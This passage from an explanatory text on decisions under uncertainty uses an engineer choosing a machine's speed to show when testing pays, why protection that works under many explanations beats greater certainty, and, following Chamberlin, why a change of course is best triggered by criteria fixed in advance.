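
Testing first is cheapest when P is between about 0.01 and 0.8. Below that range, the engineer can run the machine at full speed without testing. Above it, the test would probably only confirm that the machine should run slowly, so it isn't worth a dollar.

This calculation leaves out the possibility that neither explanation is true. If the friction coefficient were 0.1, the block would slide 1.15 m even at the slower speed. A strong enough raised lip at the edge of the table would catch the block whatever the friction was. When a mistake would be serious, protection that works under many explanations is often more useful than greater certainty about which one is true.

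Chamberlin also saw the opposite danger, that someone who weighs every small piece of evidence may keep changing course. He thought a poorer policy followed consistently could do better than wavering between good ones. An engineer can limit this by deciding in advance what would justify a change, such as two consecutive slides more than 0.1 m longer than predicted, and running the machine at the chosen speed until that happens.
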